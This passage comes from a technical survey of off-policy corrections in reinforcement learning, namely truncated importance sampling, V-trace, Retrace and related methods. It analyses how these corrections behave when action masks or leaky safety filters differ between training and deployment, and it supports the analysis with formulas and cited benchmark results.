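Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, first tried to remove the gap at its source by patching the generator to return its true sampling probabilities and to compute its last layer more precisely. This reduced the gap but did not eliminate it. They then tested TIS on grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct against three alternatives, which were leaving the sampler's probabilities out, putting them directly into PPO's clipped ratio, and weighting by the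 uncapped ratio. TIS worked consistently, but the three alternatives did not.

The same lecture reports tests with 8-bit sampling, which speeds up text generation by storing the model's numbers less precisely. Generation took about 70% of the training time in the 32B set-up. On the 0.5B model, 8-bit integer sampling raised the largest probability gap from about 0.4 to about 1.0. Without a correction, performance was worse. With TIS, the 32B model trained on 8-bit samples performed as well as one trained on 16-bit samples with TIS, and better than one trained on 16-bit samples without it. On a 1.5B model with smaller gaps, TIS did not always help, but it did no harm.

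These gaps are differences in probability, so it is hard to tell from them how often the cap acted. If the generator gives a token a probability of 1 and the trainer gives it 0, the ratio is near zero and the cap has no effect. The leaky filter lowers C's probability by only 0.198, but it suppresses that same action every time, whereas the engine figures are the worst cases among many tokens.

*AIS* (2026) reports that 8-bit sampling can make training collapse, although early on the mismatch helps by making the samples more varied. Its method mixes the uncorrected and fully weighted gradients in proportions recalculated for each batch. The method matched 16-bit sampling on most tasks while generating text 1.5 to 2.76 times as fast. One of its inputs is the effective sample size, which drops sharply when a C appears in the batch. Under a safeguard, the method would therefore probably weaken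 the correction in exactly the batches that contain evidence about C.

### How large the ratios are in practice

The best measurements of ratio sizes come from *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which compares a sampled token's odds, p/(1 − p), in the two programs. Among about 12 million tokens from a conventional 14-billion-parameter model, the odds never differed by more than a factor of about 8, and 99.9% of tokens stayed within a factor of 2. By comparison, the leaky filter changes C's odds by a factor of about 125.

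Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few specialised subnetworks, have much larger gaps because a rounding error can change which subnetworks run. About one token in a thousand differed by a factor of more than 7. In one such model after training, a term of 22.9 dominated the second moment, close to the leaky filter's total of 20.6. The variance that truncation has to control can therefore be as large in these models as under a safeguard.

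A cap biases the gradient much more for the leaky filter than for engine mismatch. Yu and colleagues calculated that, leaving rewards aside, a cap of 2 shifts the average gradient by 0.0078 under engine mismatch on an untrained mixture-of-experts model. The same calculation for the leaky filter gives about 0.19, or 25 times as much. A cap that has little effect under engine mismatch can therefore remove most of the correction a safeguard needs.

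They also trained three mixture-of-experts models on grade-school mathematics, with three seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks. Their method, calibrated importance sampling (CIS), lowers the cap for tokens the model is confident about.

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 31.0 | 35.8 | 68.3 |
| Exact token ratio | 32.5 | 35.5 | 68.7 |
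| TIS, cap of 2 | 31.4 | 36.0 | 69.1 |
| IcePop (two-sided mask) | 34.2 | 36.7 | 69.0 |
| Sequence-level truncation | 32.3 | 36.0 | 69.0 |
| Sequence-level mask | 31.2 | 36.1 | 68.7 |
| CIS | 34.8 | 37.2 | 69.9 |

TIS scored less than one point higher than no correction on every model, and on Qwen1.5-MoE its results varied by about 2.5 points between seeds. These results support a fixed cap much less strongly than the 32B results do. CIS did best throughout, but it would treat a safeguard as an error to suppress. With the setting used here, it would cap C's ratio at 2.84.

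Training Qwen1.5-MoE with a cap of 1.13 reduced its average accuracy from 28.9 to 8.9, even though the cap affected only about 4% of tokens. Yu and colleagues attribute the drop to where the cap introduces bias, since a tight fixed cap acts mostly on tokens the model is unsure about. Removing a little weight can evidently ruin training if the removal is concentrated, and a safeguard concentrates it on one behaviour.

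The other variant also raised small weights, and accuracy fell to 6.0. Such a floor would be wrong in principle for a mask added after training, because blocked actions need a weight of zero.

In these experiments, TIS corrects towards the training program's version of the policy, but users usually interact with the generation program's version. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* that the generation program's policy is the real objective. If developers will remove a safeguard before deployment, however, users won't interact with the sampling policy, so correcting away from it is right.

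### LlamaRL's one-sided cap

*LlamaRL* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a training system at Meta that generates samples and trains at the same time, so the samples are always at least slightly stale. The system caps each token's ratio but sets no lower limit. Caps between 2 and 10 worked well.

LlamaRL argues against PPO's clip because it keeps the learner near the sampler. That makes sense when the sampler is the learner's previous version, but LlamaRL's sampler may be several updates old, run at lower precision and use different sampling settings, so there is little reason to keep the learner near it. The argument is stronger for a safeguard, because a developer who plans to remove a filter doesn't want the learner to stay close to the filtered policy.

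There is little experimental evidence for preferring the cap to PPO's clip. The main text says the cap worked better in early tests, but the appendix says only that it was on par or slightly better. The evidence for using some correction is stronger. On more varied training data, 8B and 70B models were sporadically unstable without the ratios and stable with them. On two mathematics test sets, an 8B model trained with the ratios also matched one trained on-policy.

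*LlamaRL* does not report how large its ratios were, but samples a few updates old are unlikely to produce many near 100. The stability result probably still carries over to a safeguard, because the variance bound holds for any ratio. The accuracy result probably does not, because even a cap of 10, the top of the recommended range, would leave C with a tenth of its weight.

### The learning-rate explanation

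Capping or masking the ratios sometimes delays a collapse without preventing it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw four Qwen3-14B runs fail when gradients suddenly exploded, including runs that were nominally on-policy. Their work popularised masking whole answers. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested truncation and masking on Qwen3-4B, whose uncorrected training collapsed at around step 300. Token-level truncation prevented the collapse, but most of the other corrections eventually failed, and more completely than the uncorrected run.

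Token-level masking failed, although it used the same cap of 2 as the successful method and differed only in dropping tokens above the cap instead of capping their weights. This is the best-controlled comparison of truncation and masking, and it favours truncation, but IcePop's results show that masking sometimes does better.

*Beyond Precision* traces the instability to the optimiser. The gradient norm and the gap between the two programs grew together, and cutting the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ kept the gap small. The gap therefore depends partly on where training takes the weights. A standard inequality shows why smaller steps help. For a learning rate η and a constant L that measures how quickly the gradient changes, the expected improvement in J from one step is at least

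$$
\eta\big(\|\nabla J\|^2+\nabla J\cdot\text{bias}\big)-\frac{L\eta^2}{2}\big(\|\nabla J+\text{bias}\|^2+\text{variance}\big)
$$

Halving η halves the progress in the first term but cuts the penalty for noise to a quarter.

A low learning rate from the start would waste time, so the proposed schedule keeps the initial rate for a while, then halves it at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its initial value. The interval is based on a surge in answer length, which is an early warning sign because the bound on the gradient error grows with the square of that length. In these runs, the average answer grew from about 1,000 to over 3,000 tokens within a few steps. An interval of about 1.8 times the step at which this surge occurred worked best. For the 4B model, the surge occurred at step 110. Intervals of 125 and 204 steps kept training stable, while 250 only postponed the collapse.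 The schedule also stabilized the run with token-level masking and improved accuracy when combined with truncation.

The gap a safeguard creates doesn't depend on the size of the updates, because developers put it there on purpose. A lower learning rate doesn't remove the harm from truncation either, because the bias is in the same term as the progress. For the leaky filter with a cap of 2, the bias cancels about 90% of the first term at every learning rate. The schedule could still help indirectly, because smaller steps average the noise over more batches, which would let a developer raise the cap and recover more of C's weight.

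### Selective Importance Sampling

*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cap with a random test, called Selective Importance Sampling (SIS). SIS accepts a sampled token with probability ρ/M, where ρ is the token's ratio and M is the largest ratio of any token at that position. An accepted token gets a weight of one, and a rejected token keeps its ordinary ratio.

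They argue that the weight of one adds no bias, because accepted tokens follow the target policy exactly. This is true of the accepted tokens taken alone. But the test also changes the distribution of the rejected tokens, so ρ is no longer the right weight for them. Averaged over the test, a token's weight is

$$
\frac{\rho}{M}\cdot 1+\Big(1-\frac{\rho}{M}\Big)\rho=\rho\Big(1+\frac{1-\rho}{M}\Big)
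$$

This equals ρ only when ρ is 1. The most under-sampled token has ρ = M, so it always passes and gets a weight of 1. In the three-action example, SIS gives C a weight of 1 instead of 100, while truncation at 2 would give it a weight of 2.

In practice, SIS looks for M only among the sampler's ten most likely tokens and leaves all others to the underlying algorithm. A token that a filter has made a hundred times rarer would often fall outside the top ten. PPO's clip or a cap would then set its weight, just as it would without SIS.

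SIS nevertheless did well on stale data. With Qwen3-8B, the average scores on four mathematics benchmarks were:

| Weighting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Every token weighted one | 47.3 |
| Token ratio, no cap or clip | 48.1 |
| GRPO | 49.1 |
| GRPO with SIS | 52.6 |
| Capped token ratio (CISPO) | 54.4 |
| DAPO (GRPO with a higher upper limit) | 51.2 |
| DAPO with SIS | 55.1 |

The six-point difference between the uncapped and capped ratios is good evidence that truncation helps when the mismatch comes from staleness. SIS kept its advantage over the plain algorithms when the trainer reused each batch for up to 16 updates. SIS also reduced instability on a mixture-of-experts model where DAPO collapsed.

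Li, Li and colleagues don't report the ratios, but we can infer roughly how large they were from the acceptance rates. In the exact version of the test, a token passes with overall probability 1/M. They report that a large fraction of tokens passed, so M, the largest ratio among the common tokens, was usually small. If half the tokens pass, for example, M is 2. With the leaky filter, M is 100, so only one sample in a hundred would pass.

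## V-trace and Retrace: correcting the value estimates

Clipping and truncation change how much a sampled action counts in the update. The update also depends on the action's advantage, which varies with the policy that acts afterwards. PPO and many other methods estimate the advantage with a critic, a network trained to predict returns. If the critic was trained on data collected with the safeguard on, its predictions include the effect of the safeguard's later interventions. Weighting the updates to the actor, the policy being trained, doesn't remove that error, even if the weights are correct. V-trace and Retrace use importance ratios to correct the critic.

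### How a guarded critic misleads the actor

Suppose the policy makes one decision before the three-action example. It can stay out and earn 0, or enter the state where it picks A, B or C, which earn 1, 0 and −5. It enters half the time, and a mask blocks C during training but not at deployment. The mask doesn't affect the first decision, so that decision's importance ratio is one.

Entering has a value of −0.5 under the bare policy but 0.625 in the guarded data. The correct gradient on the logit for entering is −0.125, but a critic trained on the guarded data gives +0.156. So the actor learns to enter a state where, without the mask, it will take the dangerous action one time in five. If the mask is instead added only after training, the critic values entering at −0.5, and the policy learns to avoid a state that the mask would have made safe.

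The bias in the policy gradient comes from using the critic or the recorded return to estimate the value of later steps. An error in the current state's baseline adds no bias if the sampling policy has full support and the importance weights are exact.

Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *COPC*, call this problem "advantage staleness" and separate it from errors in the actor's weights. Let Δ be the error in an action's weight, e the error in its advantage, ρ the exact ratio and A the true advantage. The bias in the update is then the average of

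$$
\big(\Delta A+\rho\,e+\Delta\,e\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)
$$

With exact weights, Δ is zero and the bias is ρe, which is the whole problem in the entry example. If the rule drops an action, Δ equals −ρ and the two terms containing e cancel, so the critic's error has no effect, but the actor learns nothing from that action.

*Align and Filter* (Honari, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a lower bound on how much an update improves the policy. The bound starts at zero when it is computed with the learner's own advantage, but with the sampling policy's advantage it is already negative before the first update if the learner and the sampler differ.

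### V-trace and its two caps

A critic usually learns from the temporal-difference (TD) error, r + γV(s′) − V(s). This is the reward plus the discounted value predicted for the next state, minus the value predicted for the current state. Learning settles when the error averages zero, which on data from the sampling policy μ happens when V is the value function of μ.

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, designed V-trace for a system in which many machines play games while a central learner runs several updates ahead of them. V-trace trains the critic's prediction for state s_t towards

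$$
v_t=V(s_t)+\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\Big(\prod_{i=t}^{k-1}\min(\bar c,\rho_i)\Big)\min(\bar\rho,\rho_k)\,\big(r_k+\gamma V(s_{k+1})-V(s_k)\big)
$$

where ρ_k is the ordinary importance ratio, and ρ̄ and c̄ are caps with ρ̄ at least as large as c̄. If the sampler and the target are the same and the caps are at least 1, every ratio is one and the formula reduces to the ordinary multi-step return.

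The cap ρ̄ determines what the critic converges to. Learning settles where the capped TD error averages zero in every state:

$$
\sum_a\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a\mid s),\,\pi(a\mid s)\big)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)=0
$$

So V(s) is a weighted average of the action values, and it equals the value of the policy

$$
\pi_{\bar\rho}(a\mid s)=\frac{\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(a\mid s),\,\pi(a\mid s)\big)}{\sum_b\min\big(\bar\rho\,\mu(b\mid s),\,\pi(b\mid s)\big)}
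$$

The policy that V-trace evaluates depends on the clipping threshold ρ̄. If the sampling policy can take every action the target policy can, and ρ̄ is large enough, V-trace evaluates the target policy. As ρ̄ approaches zero, the evaluated policy approaches the sampling policy. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay* (Schmitt, Hessel and Simonyan, 2019) gives an extreme case in which one policy almost always turns left and the other almost always turns right. With ρ̄ = 1, V-trace evaluates a policy that turns each way half the time, and more data does not correct this.

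The cap c̄ controls how far back a TD error affects the value estimates. The product of the capped importance ratios, called the trace, scales the effect of the TD error at step k on the value estimate of an earlier state. Because the ratios multiply, they need a tight cap to keep the variance down. A lower c̄ slows learning but cannot change the final value, because it only rescales TD errors that already average zero at that value.

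The actor then follows

$$
\min(\bar\rho,\rho_t)\,\big(r_t+\gamma v_{t+1}-V(s_t)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)
$$

This is truncated importance sampling with a corrected advantage. The formula uses v at the next state because v_t already contains the current action's ratio, so using v_t would count that ratio twice.

### Retrace

Retrace, from Munos, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2016), in *Safe and efficient off-policy reinforcement learning*, learns a value Q(s,a) for each action. It changes the value of the action taken at step t by a step in the direction of

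$$
\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}\Big(\prod_{i=t+1}^{k}c_i\Big)\Big(r_k+\gamma\sum_a\pi(a\mid s_{k+1})\,Q(s_{k+1},a)-Q(s_k,a_k)\Big),\qquad c_i=\lambda\min(1,\rho_i)
$$

Here λ is a setting between 0 and 1. The inner sum averages the next state's action values under the target policy π, including those of actions the sampler did not take. The probabilities in that average come from π, so no large ratio appears.

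Munos and colleagues prove that the expected update shrinks the largest error by at least a factor of γ, and that its only fixed point is the target policy's value. The proof holds for any trace coefficient c_i between zero and the exact ratio. A smaller coefficient cuts the trace and slows learning, but doesn't change the value the update converges to. They compare Retrace with three other coefficients: the exact ratio, which gives very high variance; a constant λ, which can fail when the policies are far apart; and λπ(a|s), known as tree backup, which cuts traces even when the data are on-policy.

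This result holds for any pair of policies, but it may not cover a mask because the expected update assumes that the learner can see what follows every action in every state. For learning from trajectories, Munos and colleagues require the sampler to visit every state and action infinitely often. V-trace's convergence proof requires only that the sampler visit every state infinitely often and that the average capped ratio stay above zero.

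### What the critics learn under a mask

The table gives the value each method assigns to the state with A, B and C once learning has settled. Entering that state is worthwhile when the value is above zero. Here q is the value Retrace's critic gives to C when no data have corrected it.

| Critic | Mask removed after training | Leaky filter removed | Mask added after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct value | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.625 |
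| No correction | 0.625 | 0.614 | −0.50 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 1 | 0.625 | 0.611 | 0.625 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 10 | 0.625 | 0.488 | 0.625 |
| V-trace, ρ̄ = 100 | 0.625 | −0.50 | 0.625 |
| Retrace | 0.5 + 0.2q | −0.50 | 0.625 |

When the developer removes the mask after training, V-trace gives the value of the guarded policy, whatever the cap ρ̄. The smaller of ρ̄μ and π is zero for C and keeps A and B in their usual proportions, so normalising it gives the masked policy. In effect, V-trace assigns C the average value of its state, so V = 0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2V, which gives V = 0.625.

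This mistake would not show up during V-trace training. The sampler still visits every state it needs, and the average capped ratio is 0.8, so the critic converges smoothly to an accurate prediction of the guarded return. The guarded return is the wrong quantity to predict only because the mask will be gone in deployment.

Retrace does take C into account, but the data contain no examples of what C does. If the table of values starts at zero, C's estimated value q stays at zero and the state is worth 0.5. Entering looks worthwhile whenever q is above −2.5. In a neural network, q also drifts as the network learns about other actions, so Retrace's implicit assumption about C depends on how the network extrapolates, and it can be better or worse than V-trace's.

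A developer can deliberately choose what value to assume for blocked actions. One of Munos and colleagues' proofs requires suitable starting values, and they suggest the lowest possible return for every action. Under a mask, this would also assume the lowest possible return for blocked actions, which can be far too pessimistic. With rewards between −5 and 5 and γ = 0.99, the lowest possible return is −500, which would give the state a value of −99.5. The policy would then avoid any state where it still gave a blocked action appreciable probability.

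Implementation details can also change the assumption. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy TD-Learning via Generalized Bellman Operators* (Chen, Maguluri and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version of Retrace that replaces the average over the next actions with one sampled action's value times its ratio. With full support, the two versions are equal on average. Under a mask, the sampled version leaves C out of the sum, which amounts to setting q to zero, even if the critic assigns C a pessimistic value.

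If the safeguard substitutes a fallback and the log records proposals, every ratio is one and both methods learn the guarded value.

### When the mask arrives later

Both methods get the value right when the mask is added after training. Under V-trace, A and B each have a ratio of 1.25 and C has a ratio of zero. A cap of 1 scales A and B down equally, so their proportions remain correct and V-trace learns the guarded policy's value. It learns that same value when the developer removes the mask after training, but there it is wrong because the deployed policy is unguarded. Retrace averages over A and B with the guarded probabilities and ignores its estimate of C's value.

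The cap matters again if the deployed system has a fallback that replaces C with B. The target probabilities are then 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and B's ratio is about 1.67. The correct value is 0.5, but V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 gives 0.625 because it gives B too little weight. Retrace still gives 0.5.

Both methods cut the trace to zero at a blocked action, so nothing that happens afterwards affects the value estimates of earlier states. This is correct because the deployed system could never have taken that action. With the mask that blocks 1% of the probability at each of 1,000 tokens, caps of 1 keep V-trace's weights from rising above one, but the trace stays above zero for the whole answer in only one case in 23,000.

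A reward at the end therefore affects the updates to early tokens mostly through the critic's predictions for the states in between. Most of those predictions are based on text that follows a blocked token, so the critic has to generalise from text the deployed system cannot write to text it can. V-trace and Retrace rely on this generalisation to avoid the very high variance of the exact weight.

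### The leaky filter

For a soft safeguard, the two methods differ most in how they treat the rare action, C. Its ratio is 100, and V-trace with the usual cap of 1 gives the state a value of 0.611, almost the same as with no correction. The actor needs a value below zero to learn to avoid the state, and this requires a cap ρ̄ above 50. With a cap of 50, a single sample of C moves the critic 50 times as far as an ordinary TD error of the same size.

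Retrace reaches the correct value without any weight above one. Whenever the filter lets C through, the critic learns something about C's value, and the average over π gives that value a weight of 0.2. If C always earns −5, a table of values can in principle learn this from a single sample. In 1,000 visits to the state, the filter lets C through about twice. A weighted average of returns depends on that count, so chance alone gives C's contribution a typical error of about 70%. Retrace's estimate doesn't depend on the count once the critic has learned C's value.

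That advantage depends on the critic learning C's value accurately, which is difficult because C is so rare. After 500 visits, there is still a 37% chance that C has never occurred, and until it does, Retrace relies on a guess about its value, as it does under a mask. A neural network also fits the common actions first. C makes up 0.2% of the critic's training samples in this state but has 20% of the weight in the average used to update earlier states, so the hundredfold mismatch is still present in the critic's training. Oversampling C when training the critic would reduce this mismatch without biasing Q(s,C), because every added sample still shows the outcome of taking C in that state.

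The finite-sample bounds from Chen and colleagues also show how demanding a soft safeguard is. In all their bounds, the number of samples needed for an error ε grows roughly as 1/ε², and also as the inverse square of how often the sampler visits its rarest state and action. If C is that rarest action, the filter makes it 100 times rarer and raises the bound by a factor of 10,000. In the bound for their version of Retrace, the largest importance ratio adds another factor of about 2,500. (The original version, which averages over next actions, avoids the noise behind this second factor.)

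Retrace still does far better than uncapped importance sampling, where the bound includes the largest ratio raised to a power that grows with the number of steps. With a ratio of 100, γ = 0.99 and ten steps, that factor is nearly 10⁴⁰. These are upper limits, so training may need far fewer samples. The bounds do not apply under a hard mask, because Chen and colleagues assume that the sampler can take every action, and a hard mask gives the rarest action zero probability.

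They also bound the error from capping the ratio inside the TD error, but the bound is too loose to help here. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, no value can exceed 100, but for a filter like the leaky one and a cap of 2, the bound is about 1,940 if the filter has no effect in some other states.

### The actor still needs its own correction

Retrace supplies action values, not a policy gradient. If the actor updates only the sampled actions, it needs their importance ratios, and truncating those ratios brings back the bias of truncated importance sampling. A critic with a value for every action can fill in what the cap removes. For one state, the full update is

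$$
\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\min(\rho,c)\,(Q-V)\,\nabla\log\pi\big]+\sum_{a:\,\rho(a)>c}\big(\pi(a)-c\,\mu(a)\big)\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(a\mid s)
$$

The weights in the second term are exactly what the cap removed. ACER, an actor-critic method that Ziyu Wang and colleagues published in 2017, combines Retrace with a correction of this form. Espeholt and colleagues list ACER and Reactor, a 2018 agent, among the systems that use Retrace.

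For the leaky filter with a cap of 2, the second term restores C's missing weight of 0.196. Once the critic has learned that C is worth −5, the average update is the exact gradient, (0.75, 0.15, −0.90), and no sample gets a weight above 2. Under a hard mask, C's entire contribution comes from the critic's estimate q, so the actor follows the gradient that would be correct if C's reward were q.

Neither V-trace nor Retrace changes which states appear in the actor's data. In the braking example, the state that follows C would still need the prefix weight or more data, even with a perfect critic.

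### V-trace in games

Espeholt and colleagues compared four ways of handling stale data on five three-dimensional tasks from DeepMind Lab:

- V-trace corrected both the actor and the critic.
- One-step importance sampling weighted the actor's update but trained the critic on uncorrected returns.
- The ε-correction added a tiny constant, 10⁻⁶, to avoid taking the logarithm of a probability near zero.
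- The last version made no correction.

They ran each version without replay, where the data were only slightly stale, and with replay, where half of each batch came from a store of older experience. Each cell gives the average final return for the best three of 24 hyperparameter settings, first without replay and then with it.

| Task | V-trace | One-step | ε-correction | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
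| Water maze | 46.8 / 47.1 | 51.8 / 54.7 | 44.2 / 30.4 | 40.3 / 35.0 |
| Keys and doors | 32.9 / 35.8 | 35.9 / 34.4 | 27.3 / 30.2 | 29.1 / 21.1 |
| Laser tag | 31.3 / 34.5 | 25.4 / 26.4 | 4.3 / 3.9 | 5.0 / 2.8 |
| Finding goals | 229.2 / 250.8 | 215.8 / 204.8 | 107.7 / 101.5 | 94.9 / 85.0 |
| Collecting fruit | 43.8 / 46.9 | 43.7 / 41.6 | 41.5 / 37.6 | 16.1 / 11.2 |

Comparing V-trace with the one-step method most directly tests the effect of correcting the critic. With replay, V-trace did better on four tasks, by 4% to 31%, and it was the only version that replay improved on every task. Weighting the actor usually produced the larger gain. In laser tag with replay, weighting the actor raised the return from 2.8 to 26.4, and also correcting the critic raised it to 34.5.

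Both importance-sampling methods capped the ratios at 1, which worked better than caps of 10 or 100. A cap of 1 suits data from a slightly older policy, where most ratios are near 1. The same cap would leave a critic trained under the leaky filter almost uncorrected, so these results support using V-trace to correct for stale data more than for a change in safeguards.

### V-trace far from the sampling policy

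Schmitt and colleagues prove that V-trace's policy gradient can favour the wrong action even when the value function is perfect. In their example, two actions are worth 2 and 5. The sampler picks them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy picks each half the time. Capping the importance weights at 1 leaves the better action with a fifth of its proper weight. This lowers its effective value from 5 to 1, so the update favours the action worth 2.

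The example leaves out the baseline, which Espeholt and colleagues' algorithm normally subtracts. With any baseline between 2 and 5, the update favours the better action, because samples of the worse one then lower its probability. A baseline doesn't remove the bias in general. In the three-action example, truncation gave B's logit the wrong sign even with a baseline, and a critic that overvalues entering a state can push the actor toward the wrong action at an earlier step.

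The experiments are therefore stronger evidence of the problem than the proof is. On 30 DeepMind Lab tasks, V-trace agents did much worse when all their data came from replay. When one-eighth of each batch was fresh, they learned stably and needed less experience than agents trained only on fresh data. When agents with different settings shared their experience, which made the data more off-policy, they did worse than agents without replay. Raising the cap to 2 or 4 did not help.

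Schmitt and colleagues also derive how much fresh data is enough to preserve the best action. In their two-action example, just over a quarter of the data is enough if both data sources visit the state equally often. If developers plan to remove a safeguard after training, collecting fresh data from the target policy means running without the safeguard, which may be what it is supposed to prevent. If they plan to add one, they need to switch it on during some of the training, which is usually much easier.

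"Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Shared Experience Replay" ignores states where the policy that V-trace implicitly evaluates is too far from the target policy, which made sharing experience beneficial. The test compares whole distributions, so unlike a test based on sampled ratios, it can detect a filter before C appears in the data. The KL divergence is about 0.70 for the leaky filter with a cap of 1, and infinite for a hard mask. The test is useful as a warning, but as a training rule it would discard the states where the safeguard matters.

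### Retrace on Atari games

Munos and colleagues tested Retrace on 60 Atari games with an agent that replayed short sequences from a large memory. Retrace scored best on 30 games and tree backup on 15 of the others. Both learned much faster than one-step Q-learning early on and stayed ahead. The method that uses a constant coefficient λ was much more sensitive to the value of λ, which fits the theory that this method is safe only when the two policies are close.

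The Atari agent chose actions from its Q-values and had no separate actor, so the experiment tests Retrace only as a critic. The older policies in its memory also left every action possible, so the experiment doesn't show how well Retrace estimates the value of actions that a safeguard has made very rare or impossible.

### Language models, with and without a critic

Hu and colleagues tested V-trace and their own method, COPC, on stale data from language models. COPC drops tokens whose ratios fall outside a set range, and separately corrects the returns used by the actor and the critic. It weights each TD error by that token's ratio, clipped above and below, and does not multiply ratios across the tokens of an answer.

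They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct to solve mathematics problems with tools and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to answer questions with a search engine. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks and seven search benchmarks. AReaL uses a decoupled PPO objective, and DAPO has no critic.

| Method | Mathematics | Search |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 43.6 | 37.4 |
| V-trace | 45.4 | 37.8 |
| DAPO | 46.4 | 41.3 |
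| AReaL | 48.3 | 41.8 |
| COPC without return correction | 48.1 | 40.8 |
| COPC | 50.3 | 44.6 |

The last two rows differ only in the correction to the returns and advantages, which added 2.2 points in mathematics and 3.8 in search. Without it, the search run also deteriorated sharply late in training. This is good evidence that a stale critic harms language-model training and that correcting the actor alone removes only part of the harm.

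V-trace itself improved little on PPO, and its shrinking traces are a likely reason. If token ratios typically differ from 1 by 10%, a product of ratios capped at 1 falls to about 0.014 after 100 tokens. A reward at the end of a long answer then reaches the early tokens almost entirely through the critic. COPC avoids this because it never multiplies the ratios together.

COPC's two-sided limit would work badly when a safeguard changes between training and use. With a window from 0.8 to 1.2, for example, action C in the leaky filter case would get a weight of 1.2 instead of 100, and the critic would value the state at 0.61. If a mask were added after training, the lower limit would raise C's weight from zero to 0.8. The critic would then value the state at −0.18 instead of 0.625, because its estimate would still include an action that the deployed system cannot take.

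Hu and colleagues also found that the actor's window and the critic's window need tuning together. Widening the critic's window improved accuracy when the actor's window was narrow but reduced it when the actor's window was wide. This pattern held for data 8, 12 and 16 updates old. It is consistent with the bias formula, in which dropping a token also removes the harm from its wrong advantage.

Honari and colleagues' method, VACO, uses V-trace to re-estimate the advantages once per batch for the policy at the start of the update, whereas IMPALA recalculates them as the policy changes. VACO was more robust to stale data than PPO on simulated robots. For their language-model experiment, they built on GRPO, which they call the standard method for language models.

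Critic-free methods suit language models partly because a critic is usually another large network to store and train. The reward also often arrives only once, at the end, and sampling several answers to the same prompt gives a simple baseline. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce variance with a baseline formula designed for off-policy data, and list among its advantages that it needs no critic and adds little overhead. Combined with a learning rate that falls when the effective sample size falls, this baseline kept training stable on data up to 128 steps old.

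Most of the extra computation comes from having a critic, and correcting its value estimates adds little. COPC's steps took only about 1% longer than PPO's with the same kind of asynchronous sampling. Retrace would be harder to add because it needs a value for every possible next token, and a vocabulary often contains more than 100,000 tokens.

V-trace and Retrace correct a critic's predictions, however, so they can't be used without a critic. If the safeguard is on during training, it may fix an answer that started badly. To avoid crediting the bad start for that fix, a critic-free method has to either include the later tokens' importance ratios, which adds variance, or sample some answers with the safeguard set as it will be at deployment.

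## Training choices that shrink the mismatch

Developers can often avoid a large mismatch rather than correct for it afterwards. The simplest way is to use the same safeguard in sampling, in the update and at deployment. The training data then come from the system users will interact with, every importance ratio starts at one, and the update follows the gradient of J_guard, the guarded system's return.

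*RECREG* (2026), a shielding method, runs one shielded policy in both training and deployment. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) also optimizes the return of the shielded system. Both methods revise the shield during training as they learn more about what is safe. Trajectories collected under an earlier shield come from a slightly different system, so the log has to record the probabilities that shield produced.

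This choice commits the developer to running the safeguard permanently. That is practical for a mask on invalid actions, which takes little compute, but not for a human supervisor or a planner that is too slow for everyday use.

### Charging for each intervention

If the safeguard will be absent in use, the developer can keep it on during sampling and subtract a penalty h whenever it intervenes. Suppose the safeguard replaces a blocked action c with a fallback f, and the log records proposals. Each blocked proposal then appears in the data with the reward r(f) − h. For one decision, the average update is

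$$
\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}} r(a)\,\nabla\pi(a)+\sum_{c\ \text{blocked}}\big(r(f)-h\big)\,\nabla\pi(c)
$$

The bare policy's true gradient uses r(c) where the training update uses r(f) − h, so the update is exact when h = r(f) − r(c). This penalty depends on r(c), which nobody has observed. In the three-action example, suppose A earns 1, B earns 0 and C earns −5, and the safeguard replaces C with B.

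| Penalty | Update to A | Update to B | Update to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| 1 | +0.35 | −0.09 | −0.26 |
| 5 (correct) | +0.75 | +0.15 | −0.90 |
| 20 | +2.25 | +1.05 | −3.30 |

The log records the actions the policy proposed, so no sample needs an importance weight. However, one fixed penalty can't be right for blocked actions that would do different amounts of harm.

For continuous commands, developers often make the penalty proportional to the squared distance between the proposed and executed commands. Take the earlier steering example, in which the return equals the executed command and the safeguard limits commands to 1. Without a penalty, training raises the mean proposal forever. With a penalty weight w, the mean settles where

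$$
P(u<1)=2w\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(u-1,\,0)\big]
$$

where u is the proposed command. If proposals have a standard deviation of 1, the mean settles 0.86 above the limit for w = 0.1, 0.11 above it for w = 0.5, and 0.56 below it for w = 2. The weight therefore decides how cautious the bare policy becomes. Markgraf and colleagues tested weights from 0.1 to 2 and found that large ones could make the pendulum agents much worse when they treated the safeguard as part of the environment.

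They also explain that a penalty in the reward passes through the value function, so it discourages actions that lead to interventions later. A distance term in the policy's loss affects only the action currently proposed, and can push it to the edge of the safe set but not into its interior.

### Ending the episode at an intervention

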